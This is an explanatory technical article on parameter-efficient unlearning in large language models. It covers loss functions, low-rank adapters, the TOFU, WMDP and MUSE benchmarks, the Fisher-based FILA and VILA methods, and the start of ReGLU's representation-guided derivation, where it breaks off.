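# Representation-guided parameter-efficient unlearning in large language models

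## What is unlearning, and what are low-rank updates and representations?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model (LLM), this knowledge may be a private person's details, the text of a novel, or facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. Parameter-efficient unlearning trains a small number of added weights and leaves the billions of original weights unchanged. Representation-guided methods use the model's internal activations to determine what those added weights may change. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReGLU, a method that combines the two approaches.

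In the standard setting, a model has been trained on a full dataset. Part of that data is the forget set, whose influence must be removed, and the rest is the retain set, on which the model should behave as before. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone would remove that influence. The resulting model, called the retrained reference, is the ideal against which researchers judge methods that use less compute. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this exact unlearning from approximate unlearning, which tries to reach the same behaviour without retraining from scratch. For a modern LLM, exact unlearning takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request.

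Early research tried to make exact unlearning practical. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes one such scheme, SISA, which splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that deleting data requires retraining only the sub-models that saw it. But the developer has to plan for deletion before training begins and store many partial models. Work on LLMs has mostly turned to changing the finished model instead, through brief further training (fine-tuning) with a loss designed to make it forget.

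Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that it is hard to find every passage in a web-scale corpus that bears on a given target, so the retrained reference is impractical to produce for a real LLM. Benchmarks avoid this problem by teaching a model invented facts and then training a stand-in for the reference without some of them. When Yuan and colleagues questioned such a stand-in about the facts it had never seen, GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 74% of its answers as hallucinations. For example, one invented writer had a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother, but the stand-in said her parents were a makeup artist and a research scientist. A model that imitated the reference perfectly would make up answers in the same way. This is correct behaviour if the goal is to erase the data's influence, but it is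 unsuitable when a real person has asked to be left alone, because the model would invent details about them.

### Deleting data and disabling an ability

Unlearning began as a privacy tool, prompted by the right to erasure in European data-protection law. Copyright suits against AI companies added to the demand for it. The goal in these cases is to make the model resemble one that was never trained on a specific set of documents. *Position* (2026), which argues that LLM researchers overuse the word "unlearning", calls this dataset-defined deletion and distinguishes it from policy-defined control of behaviour, where the developer decides what the model should no longer do or know.

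The second aim matters most for dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want a model that cannot help with a biological or cyber attack even after a user gets past its refusals. *ConceptGuard* (2026) lists the shortcomings of other safeguards: developers have limited control over what a model learns from web-scale training, filtering a dual-use subject out of the data also removes its benign uses, and adversarial prompts can get past refusal training. It treats unlearning as only a candidate solution, because some methods may obscure the knowledge without removing it. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the model should ideally remain unable to show the unlearned behaviour under extraction attacks, in foreign languages and after small amounts of fine-tuning.

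A model can meet either of these aims without meeting the other. *Position* gives the example of unauthorised data that helped a model learn to solve mathematics problems. Blocking word-for-word reproduction of the data leaves its influence in place if the general skill persists, and the deletion standard allows the skill to stay only if a model retrained without the data would also have it. Conversely, a model retrained without a few hundred virology papers would fully meet the deletion standard, but it may still piece the same protocol together from textbooks and related literature, in which case the hazard would remain. A good result on one aim is therefore weak evidence of success on the other, and Xiao and colleagues test ReGLU on a benchmark for each.

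### Losses that make a model forget

An LLM gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. Gradient ascent, the simplest forgetting method, instead raises this loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising log p. As p approaches zero, log p falls towards minus infinity, so there is no minimum for the optimiser to reach.

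The trouble with gradient ascent is that it pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient ascent lowers the true token's logit with a force of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. The force is weak while the model is still confident in the token and approaches its maximum as p nears zero. Gradient ascent also raises the logit of every other token in the vocabulary in proportion to its current probability, whether or not it is a sensible replacement.

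Gradient difference (GD) adds a retain term to gradient ascent. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective as −L(forget set) + L(retain set), where L is the ordinary training loss, so minimising it pushes the loss up on the forget set and down on the retain set. Each forget example is paired with one randomly drawn retain example, which keeps the compute proportional to the size of the forget set. The retain term helps, but the forget term still has no lower bound. As an example of what can result, Yuan and colleagues describe a model that, after unlearning with gradient ascent plus a retain term, correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over.

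Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), adapts the training that teaches chatbots which of two answers people prefer. It treats each forget-set answer as the rejected member of a pair that has no preferred member, and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. The updates that suppress an unwanted answer are substantial while the model gives it about the same probability as the copy does, and they shrink toward zero as that probability falls far below the copy's. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Lizzo and Heck report that the model collapses more slowly than under gradient ascent.

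The inverted hinge loss (IHL), which Cha and colleagues introduced for use with low-rank updates, reaches a bound by another route. For one token it is

IHL = 1 + p(true token) − p(strongest rival),

where the strongest rival is whichever other token currently has the highest probability. The value can never leave the range from 0 to 2. Take a question from TOFU about the genre in which an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes. The true answer is historical fiction. Suppose, simplifying, that the next token is "Historical" with probability 0.70, "Romance" with 0.20, and anything else with 0.10. The IHL is 1 + 0.70 − 0.20 = 1.50. If training brings "Historical" down to 0.10 and "Romance" up to 0.60, it falls to 0.50. The table follows the same token further and sets the two losses side by side, with the force that each applies to the true token's logit.

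| p(true) | p(rival) | Gradient ascent: log p | Its push on the true token | IHL | Its push on the true token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | −2.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | −6.91 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The two losses start with similar force and then change in opposite directions. IHL also concentrates its effect on one alternative token. In the first row, 0.30 of the 0.35 it removes from "Historical" goes to "Romance" and 0.05 goes to the rest of the vocabulary, whereas under gradient ascent the rest would receive a third of the amount removed. With IHL, the model learns to give a fluent wrong answer. For a deletion request, that may be close to what the retrained reference would do, but Yuan and colleagues would consider it a risk because a reader may believe the answer.

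All four losses depend only on the words the model outputs. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) classify such objectives as text-based and contrast them with objectives on output distributions or hidden activations. A loss also doesn't specify which weights to change.

### Low-rank updates

Much of an LLM's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W to produce an output vector h = Wx. In a model with about seven billion weights, the most common size in unlearning research, x and h often have 4,096 entries each. A square matrix of that size has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in every layer.

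Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

h = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained weights as r times the sum of the input and output widths. At rank 32 that is 32 × 8,192 = 262,144, one sixty-fourth of the full matrix. Lower ranks and fewer adapted layers reduce the count further. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained weights than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory use.

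To compute BAx, A first turns the input x into r numbers, and B then uses those numbers as weights to add up its r columns. The correction is therefore always a combination of the same r directions. A determines which inputs cause a change and how strongly, while B determines which directions in the output space the change can take. For example, a rank-32 update to a layer with 4,096 outputs can change them only along combinations of 32 independent directions.

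By default, training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves as before. After training, the developer can add BA into W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Merging is also useful for unlearning because anyone who received the original weights and the correction as separate files could leave the correction off.

A low-rank update can use only a few directions, so the choice of directions matters. With the default starting matrices, the training gradients determine that choice. Cha and colleagues instead choose the starting matrices using Fisher information, a measure of how much each weight matters to a dataset, while Xiao and colleagues use representations.

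### Representations and their main directions

A representation is the vector of activations that a layer produces for a token. In h = Wx, the layer's input x and output h are both representations. Recording h at one layer for every token in the forget set gives a cloud of points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and doing the same for the retain set gives a second cloud. If the two clouds spread along different directions, an update could change the forget set's representations while leaving the retain set's mostly unchanged.

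To find those directions, researchers compute the second-moment matrix M = E[hhᵀ]. Each hhᵀ is a square table of the products of each entry of h with every entry, including itself, and E takes the average over tokens. For any direction q of length one, qᵀMq is the average squared component of the representations along q, or their energy in that direction. The eigenvectors of M are the directions that M stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the energy along its eigenvector. The first eigenvector is the direction with the most energy, the second is the direction with the most energy among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the representations.

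Suppose a layer has two outputs and the retain set contains two tokens, with representations (3, 1) and (1, 3). Averaging their tables of products gives M = [[5, 3], [3, 5]]. The first eigenvector of M points along (1, 1), midway between the two representations, and has eigenvalue 8. The second points along (1, −1) and has eigenvalue 2. The first direction therefore carries 8/(8 + 2) = 80% of the energy.

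Projecting a point onto a direction means dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line in that direction. The point (3, 1) projects onto the diagonal at (2, 2), leaving a perpendicular remainder of (1, −1). The squared lengths of these two parts, 8 and 2, add up to the original 10. One direction isn't enough in a real layer, so the developer keeps the top k eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Q. Their span is the representation subspace. QQᵀh is the part of h inside this subspace, and h − QQᵀh is the part in its orthogonal complement. In the two-dimensional example, an update that can only add multiples of (1, −1) never alters the diagonal component of any output. It can still disturb the retained tokens, because a fifth of their energy is perpendicular to the diagonal. How large k must be before the remainder stops mattering can only be determined by experiment.

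Xiao and colleagues call E[hhᵀ] a covariance matrix, but the usual definition subtracts the mean first and theirs doesn't. In the example, the mean is (2, 2). Subtracting it turns the two points into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have no energy along the diagonal, so the ranking of the two directions flips. Leaving the mean in makes sense if the purpose is to protect the outputs, since an update should avoid a direction that every retained token shares.

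### TOFU and how to read forget quality

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a benchmark that provides the retrained reference needed to test for deletion. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so a model can learn about them only from this dataset. The first drafts were too similar, with words like "echoes" and "tides" recurring in book titles and most of the authors born in the 1970s, so the team specified birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other attributes in the prompt. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (the 1%, 5% and 10% forget sets). The reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little enough compute to be practical. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for LLM unlearning.

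Forget quality, its main score, is the p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. For each question about a forgotten author, the experimenter computes a truth ratio for each model. This is the average probability that the model gives to five false answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer. Each probability is first adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two models' ratios and converts it into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A higher forget quality is better, and the maximum is 1.

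A p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the unlearned model and the reference, so unlearning has failed by this measure. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05 on the 1% forget set, even after ten passes over the data. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a later method that reached 0.99 on the same set. A score above 0.05 means only that the test found no significant difference in truth ratios on these questions, which doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

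Many failing p-values are so small that papers report their logarithm. The maximum is then zero, and the threshold is −1.3 in base 10. Xiao and colleagues report −16.9 for Llama-2-7B before any unlearning on the 10% set. This logarithm is almost certainly base 10, because in the same kind of comparison Maini and colleagues measured a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, whose logarithm is −18.6 in base 10 and about −43 in base e. An improvement from −17 to −8 looks large on this scale and is real progress, but at both values the test still separates the two models with near certainty.

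Scores also can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes. The 1% set has 40 questions and the 10% set has 400, and the same gap is more statistically significant with more questions. By the usual large-sample formula, a maximum gap of 0.3 between the curves gives a p-value of about 0.05 with 40 questions and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with 400. A method could therefore come equally close to the reference on both sets but score −1.3 on the 1% set and −15 on the 10% set.

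Forget quality means little if the model also loses the knowledge it should keep, so TOFU also measures model utility. It tests the model on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. Each set of questions is scored on the probability of the right answer, the word overlap with it, and a version of the truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which a single low score lowers sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. Maini and colleagues found that on the larger forget sets, the baselines reached high forget quality only in models too damaged to use.

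### WMDP, MMLU and MUSE

The usual benchmark for the second aim is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li and colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the real hazards, because publishing the hazards would defeat the purpose. The team also withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive. Two models, tested before and after unlearning, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which is decent evidence that the proxy works. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

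The unlearning method has no access to the WMDP questions. Its forget set consists of papers and documents on the same subjects, and its retain set is normally Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement. Scoring does not involve a comparison with a retrained model. Success means accuracy close to 25% on WMDP with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Li and colleagues measured the initial accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a common test model, at 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity ones, so methods can differ by only about 18 points on the cybersecurity part. The MMLU average can also hide local damage. In Li and colleagues' own unlearning run, the average fell from 58.5% to 57.0%, while scores dropped heavily in virology and computer security, the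 subjects nearest the target.

MUSE tests deletion on real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other. For the novels, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same books. Three of the six measures concern the data's owner: whether the model continues passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that it was trained on them. The other three concern the company running the model: how much utility the model keeps, and how well the method copes with larger forget sets and with repeated requests.

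Text that a model trained on tends to have a low loss, so an attacker can use the loss to try to tell forget-set passages from passages the model never saw. MUSE measures how well this attack succeeds on the unlearned model and compares the result with that for a model retrained without the forget set. Unlearning can fail this test by going too far as well as by stopping short, because an abnormally high loss makes a passage stand out just as a low one does. An unlearning objective with no lower bound encourages unlearning to go too far. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested, only one avoided severe leakage.

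## How do Fisher-based methods choose which weights to update?

Cha and colleagues found that low-rank adapters forget slowly when they start from the default matrices. They trained adapters to make GPT-Neo, a family of small open LLMs, forget 32 memorised passages. A run succeeded if, within 20 passes over the forget set (epochs), the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. With gradient difference (GD), plain LoRA did not forget enough in that time, and a higher learning rate or more epochs made the model lose much of its reasoning and dialogue ability. IHL did less damage but was even slower. With IHL, the 1.3-billion-weight model still predicted 44.6% of the tokens in the forget set correctly after all 20 epochs, while most other methods ended near 30%.

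Cha and colleagues suspect that random starting matrices and a low rank together restrict the update too much. One simple reason for a slow start is that the gradient reaching A is multiplied by B, which begins at zero, so A doesn't move on the first step. Forgetting also depends on where the adapters are placed. Adapters on only the attention layers' query and value matrices, a common choice in ordinary fine-tuning, were not enough for forgetting within 20 epochs, while adapters on the feed-forward layers succeeded much more often.

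FILA (Fisher-Initialization of Low-rank Adapters) finds the part of each weight matrix that the forget set depends on most. It moves that part into the adapter before training begins and freezes the rest.

### How FILA fills the adapter

FILA first scores every weight on each dataset by its empirical Fisher information:

F(w) = average over examples of (∂ log p(example) / ∂w)².

The derivative measures how much a small change in the weight w would alter the log-probability of an example. A weight with large squared derivatives on the forget set matters for producing that text. But many such weights matter for producing any text, because they handle grammar or common words. FILA therefore divides each weight's forget-set score by its retain-set score. The resulting ratios, one per weight, form the importance map R.

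The next step looks for a product BA of rank r that copies W as closely as possible where the ratios are high:

minimise Σᵢⱼ [Rᵢⱼ (W − BA)ᵢⱼ]².

If every ratio were 1, singular value decomposition (SVD) would solve this directly. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size, and the r largest pieces give the best copy of rank r. With a different ratio on every entry, no such formula exists, and an iterative search would use up the compute that LoRA saves. Cha and colleagues therefore give all the weights in a row the same importance, the square root of the row's summed ratios. With these values on the diagonal of a matrix D, and keeping only the r largest pieces, the solution is

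DW ≈ USVᵀ, B = D⁻¹US^½, A = S^½Vᵀ.

Suppose W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]], the ratios in the first row add up to 9, and those in the second add up to 1. D then has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, so DW = [[6, 0], [0, 3]]. A rank-one adapter keeps the 6, and dividing it by 3 to undo the scaling gives BA = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Without the importance map, SVD would have kept the 3 from W instead.

Finally, FILA replaces the frozen matrix W with W − BA, which is [[0, 0], [0, 3]] in this example. The layer then computes (W − BA)x + BAx = Wx, so the model behaves as before. A and B hold the component that FILA selected for the forget set.

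The row-wise simplification discards most of the detail in the map. If a row has 4,096 weights and all their ratios are 1, its importance is √4,096 = 64. Raising one ratio to 1,000 increases the row's importance by only 12%, to √5,095 ≈ 71. Each row of W produces one entry of the layer's output, so in practice FILA ranks outputs rather than individual weights. Within the favoured rows, the SVD then selects the largest components of W, whether or not the forget set's activations use them.

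### Faster forgetting, for better or worse

FILA speeds up forgetting. With IHL and rank 16, it cut the average number of epochs from 11.4 to 6.0 on the smallest GPT-Neo model and from 17.8 to 10.3 on the largest. It also reduced the damage to the models. On the largest, perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts it) rose from 10.4 before unlearning to 16.0 with FILA and 22.2 without it.

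The clearest evidence for the method comes from TOFU. On the 10% forget set, Llama-2-7B with IHL and rank 4 reached a forget quality (a p-value) of 0.29 with FILA and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ without it, while model utility stayed at its original 0.63. The same setup still failed on the 1% set, where forget quality was 0.00015, probably because five epochs in batches of 32 give about ten updates on that set's 40 questions, compared with more than sixty on the 400 questions in the 10% set.

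However, the gain from FILA depends on the loss. When Cha and colleagues combined FILA with GD at rank 4, model utility fell to 0.00 on all three forget sets for both Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. FILA makes the trained weights more responsive to the loss, so the model collapses sooner if the loss has no lower bound. Even with IHL, some Llama-2-7B runs on the 10% set reached the maximum forget quality and then moved away from the retrained reference as training continued, and a developer without such a reference would have no direct way to know when to stop.

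### VILA's objection to the score

In *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that FILA measures the importance of weights wrongly and takes too much compute. They propose VILA (Variance-based Importance estimation and efficient Low-rank Adaptation) instead.

The first objection concerns the average gradient. Write g for the derivative of an example's log-probability with respect to one weight, which statisticians call the score function. Its variance over a dataset is

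Var(g) = E[g²] − (E[g])².

Fisher information equals this variance only if the average gradient, E[g], is zero. At the end of training, the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero, because otherwise training could still lower the loss. But it may not be close to zero over a handpicked forget set, so VILA subtracts each dataset's squared average gradient from its Fisher information before taking the ratio.

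Suppose one weight has gradients of 3 and 3 on two forget-set questions, and another has 3 and −3. The mean squared gradient is 9 for both, so they tie under FILA. After VILA's subtraction, the first weight scores 0 and the second scores 9.

That is a correct calculation of variance, but it's far from obvious that variance is the right measure for unlearning. Changing the first weight lowers the probability of both answers, while changing the second lowers one and raises the other. Gradient ascent on the two questions would therefore move the first weight and leave the second where it is, yet VILA gives the first no importance. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, because its "Fisher" score squares the gradient of the whole dataset's loss, which is close to the term that VILA discards.

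Kim and colleagues also tested a score that replaces the variance with the size of the average gradient alone. On Llama-2-7B with IHL, this score and VILA gave almost the same log forget quality on the 1%, 5% and 10% sets, at −1.27, −0.10 and −0.34 for the average gradient and −1.27, −0.20 and −0.40 for VILA. With GD, VILA did far better, at −1.40 against −12.18 on the 5% set. So VILA's correction can help, but the theory behind it doesn't explain why the average gradient, the term it discards, works about as well under IHL.

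Two other checks support the objection. On Phi-1.5B, adding only the subtraction to FILA improved forget quality in eight of nine combinations of loss and forget set, including a rise from −5.40 to −0.85 for IHL on the 5% set. Kim and colleagues also drew a forget set at random from all of TOFU's questions, which should bring its average gradient close to that of the full data. The benefit disappeared, as their argument predicts. On Llama-2-7B, the residual forget-set score was 0.50 for FILA and 0.52 for the corrected version (lower is better).

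### The cost of the map

FILA trains few weights, but computing its map requires a gradient for every weight in the adapted model. Kim and colleagues timed this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. For the 10% forget set, computing the map took 9.10 GPU hours and the unlearning that followed took 0.12, while retraining on the retain set took 2.08. The stored maps filled 25 GB, about twice the size of the model.

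These figures show a real weakness, but they shouldn't be applied directly to other settings, because retraining on TOFU takes unusually little compute and is therefore hard to beat. The time needed to compute the map rose about fivefold from the 1% set to the 5% set, in line with the amount of data, but then rose 7.5-fold when the data only doubled. Some of the 9.10 hours is therefore probably due to the implementation or the hardware.

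VILA avoids full gradients by attaching a temporary adapter, with small random numbers in both A and B, and recording only the adapter's gradients. For each entry of A and B it computes the variance over the dataset, and then combines them:

Var(ΔWᵢⱼ) ≈ Σₖ Var(ΔBᵢₖ) Var(ΔAₖⱼ),

where k runs over the r ranks and Δ marks a gradient. At rank 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs 65,536 variances per dataset instead of 16.8 million. The total time for the 10% set, including unlearning, fell from 9.22 GPU hours to 0.36, and storage fell to 0.3 GB. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) pursues a similar saving with a trained decoder that reconstructs the full model's gradients from those of the adapters.

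The derivation behind VILA's shortcut relies on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the gradients of A and B are independent, although both come from the same gradient of W. Kim and colleagues sampled 500 gradients and found covariances near zero, but that doesn't establish independence. The second is that the adapters' average gradients are negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the objection that motivated the method. Kim and colleagues concede that this assumption isn't strictly accurate, and their implementation subtracts the averages because this gives better results.

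The shortcut is also sensitive to the random starting numbers. On Phi-1.5B with IHL, forget quality was −2.02 when their standard deviation was 0.05 and −9.54 when it was 0.10. The best setting was 0.05 for IHL, 0.10 for GD and 0.20 for NPO. The map doesn't depend on the forgetting loss used afterwards, so a reliable estimate should work best with the same setting for all three. The developer therefore has to tune it, which adds work. Still, replacing FILA's full gradients with adapter gradients, without the variance correction, barely changed forget quality, so the approximation seems to lose little of the information FILA was using.

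### VILA's results

Kim and colleagues compared plain LoRA, FILA and VILA under three loss functions. For each combination, they searched over training settings and reported the checkpoint that forgot most while keeping at least 95% of the original utility. The TOFU columns below give log forget quality for Llama-2-7B (values above −1.3 pass), and the WMDP columns give accuracy. The MUSE columns cover the benchmark's Harry Potter half. Lower values are better on WMDP and MUSE.

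| Method | TOFU 1% | TOFU 5% | TOFU 10% | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MUSE verbatim | MUSE questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −3.30 | −15.46 | −19.31 | 64% | 44% | 85.5 | 30.5 |
| GD | −3.30 | −9.92 | −16.61 | 55% | 44% | 84.7 | 17.0 |
| GD + FILA | −3.30 | −12.53 | −17.27 | 61% | 44% | 85.4 | 17.0 |
| GD + VILA | −2.17 | −1.40 | −1.18 | 37% | 43% | 66.4 | 16.5 |
| NPO | −3.30 | −13.59 | −13.84 | 57% | 44% | 14.3 | 0.3 |
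| NPO + FILA | −3.30 | −11.18 | −11.06 | 61% | 43% | 85.0 | 12.0 |
| NPO + VILA | −1.54 | −4.32 | −4.59 | 35% | 43% | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| IHL | −3.30 | −12.53 | −7.70 | 60% | 40% | 85.4 | 14.9 |
| IHL + FILA | −3.30 | −0.95 | −0.47 | 61% | 39% | 85.4 | 16.7 |
| IHL + VILA | −1.27 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 48% | 41% | 14.2 | 1.8 |

VILA improves on FILA most with GD and NPO and on real text, where FILA was weakest. With IHL, the loss that FILA was designed for, both methods pass on the two larger TOFU sets, but only VILA passes on the smallest, and only barely. On WMDP, VILA greatly lowers biology accuracy but hardly changes cybersecurity accuracy. FILA's MUSE scores are poor partly because of the 95% rule. Settings that made the model forget the novels also damaged what it was meant to keep, so the checkpoints that qualified had forgotten little.

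Kim and colleagues warn that models with verbatim scores near zero often return blanks or punctuation. VILA's score of 2.8 with NPO is in that range, though the sample answers they print are fluent. A more serious concern is that when Xiao and colleagues reran both methods as TOFU baselines, VILA's average was below FILA's for every combination of model and loss.

Kim and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-2-7B by average importance and applied the importance map only to the top quarter. On the 10% TOFU set, this gave better forget quality than applying it to every layer, under all three losses. Knowing roughly which layers matter may account for much of the benefit, which casts doubt on the value of a detailed map.

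### Is superposition the real obstacle?

Xiao and colleagues make a broader objection, which better estimates would not resolve. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so one weight serves several concepts. If the weights that matter most for an author to be forgotten also matter for authors to be retained, no selection of weights can separate the two groups. They argue that directions in a layer's representations separate them more cleanly.

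A layer with two inputs shows how scoring each weight separately can fail. Suppose forget-set tokens give the input (1, −1), retain-set tokens give (1, 1), and the gradients at the output are the same size for both. The squared gradient of each weight depends on the square of its input, which is always 1. Every ratio in the importance map is therefore 1, so the map can't show which weights to update. But an adapter with A = (1, −1) responds to the forget-set input with 1 + 1 = 2 and to the retain-set input with 1 − 1 = 0, so it can change the layer's output for forget-set tokens without changing it for retain-set tokens.

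This example supports Xiao and colleagues' preference for directions, but it doesn't require superposition, since it has only two concepts in two dimensions. The failure comes from scoring each weight separately. The full Fisher matrix also contains the products of different weights' gradients. Here those products have opposite signs on the two datasets, so including them would distinguish the datasets. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) uses Fisher information in roughly this way for ordinary fine-tuning, combining statistics of a layer's inputs and outputs to score whole directions. The objection therefore applies to how FILA and VILA use Fisher information, not to Fisher information in general.

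True superposition would also cause problems for directions. Suppose the example has a third concept, also to be retained, with input (1, 0). The two retained inputs now span the whole plane, so only A = 0 maps both to zero. Representation guidance can then reduce the interference but can't eliminate it. The argument for it depends on the retained data leaving some directions nearly unused, which has to be measured.

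The superposition argument about FILA and VILA is so far a hypothesis. Xiao and colleagues introduce it with "We hypothesize" and cite earlier research on superposition in neural networks. ReGLU's better benchmark scores are consistent with the hypothesis but can't confirm it, because ReGLU differs from the Fisher-based methods in both its training loss and its starting matrices.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites suggestive evidence from related research. In a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, attribution methods picked out largely the same neurons for different memorised passages. Superposition would produce this overlap, but so would an attribution method that mostly finds neurons active on all text. *LACUNA* also cites two studies in which the success of editing or unlearning did not depend on whether it targeted the weights that localisation had selected.

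Boglioni and colleagues isolated the problem of estimation in their own experiment. They continued training two OLMo models, with about one and seven billion weights, on the personal details of invented people. They split these people into six groups, three for the forget set and three for the retain set. Each group's data could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups, so the researchers knew which weights had stored each fact.

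Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. When the experimenters specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the details well and resisted the same attacks. Poor localisation can thus cause failure even when the forgotten and retained facts occupy separate weights. The experiment can't show how often that happens in an ordinary model, because the experimenters built in the separation.

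Estimates also go out of date during training, and FILA and VILA compute their maps only once, before it starts. *AIM* (2026), which studies unlearning in models that handle both images and text, compared Fisher scores before and after unlearning. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns) was 0.67–0.79 on the retain set and 0.61–0.66 on the forget set. *AIM* considers the retain-set scores stable enough to reuse, but at a similarity of 0.61, a map computed before training is a rough guide to the later stages.

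*RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) adjusts how much each forget-set example influences the adapter's training, rather than which weights are updated. It bases this adjustment on an estimate of how strongly each example affects the retained ones. In the paper's tests on planted trigger phrases, this removed the unwanted behaviour better than a Fisher baseline. The comparison doesn't show whether the baseline did worse because of bad estimates or because of shared weights.

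An extension of the *LACUNA* design could separate the two explanations. Experimenters could let the forget-set and retain-set facts share none, half or all of their assigned weights, and give the unlearning method the true list of those weights each time. If retained facts were still damaged more as the overlap grew, sharing would be the cause. If they stayed intact and only methods that had to estimate the list did badly, the estimates would be the cause. In an ordinary model, where no true list exists, the nearest equivalent is to compare Fisher scores for single weights with Fisher scores for directions, keeping the loss, rank and data fixed.

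## How does ReGLU derive a low-rank update from representations?

ReGLU derives its update from layer outputs rather than from scores for individual weights. Xiao and colleagues, who published the method in the *Findings of ACL 2026* in July, run samples of the forget set and the retain set through the original model. They record the outputs of every layer that will get an adapter and compare the directions in which the two sets of outputs have the most energy. RILA (Representation-guided Initialization of Low-rank Adaptation) uses these recordings to set the adapter's starting matrices. The representation orthogonal loss (ROL) uses them to penalize the adapter during training for changing outputs along directions in which the retain set's outputs have high energy.

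### From the objective to the starting matrices

An ideal update ΔW would change a layer's output substantially for forget-set inputs and leave it alone for retain-set inputs. Xiao and colleagues express this as one quantity to maximise:

(1 − β) E_forget‖ΔWx‖² − β E_retain‖ΔWx‖².

Here x is the layer's input, ‖ΔWx‖ is the length of the change in its output, and each E is an average over one dataset. β lies between 0 and 1 and determines how heavily changes on the retain set count against the update.

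The derivation is restricted to updates of the form ΔW = QQᵀW₀, where W₀ is the original weight matrix and the columns of Q are r perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's output space. For an input x, the original output is h = W₀x, so the update produces QQᵀh, the projection of h onto the span of those vectors. The average squared length of this projection, which is the energy of the outputs along those directions, equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of QᵀE[hhᵀ]Q.

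Write Cov_F for E[hhᵀ] on the forget set and Cov_R for the same average on the retain set. The objective then becomes

tr(Qᵀ Cov_Δ Q), where Cov_Δ = (1 − β) Cov_F − β Cov_R.

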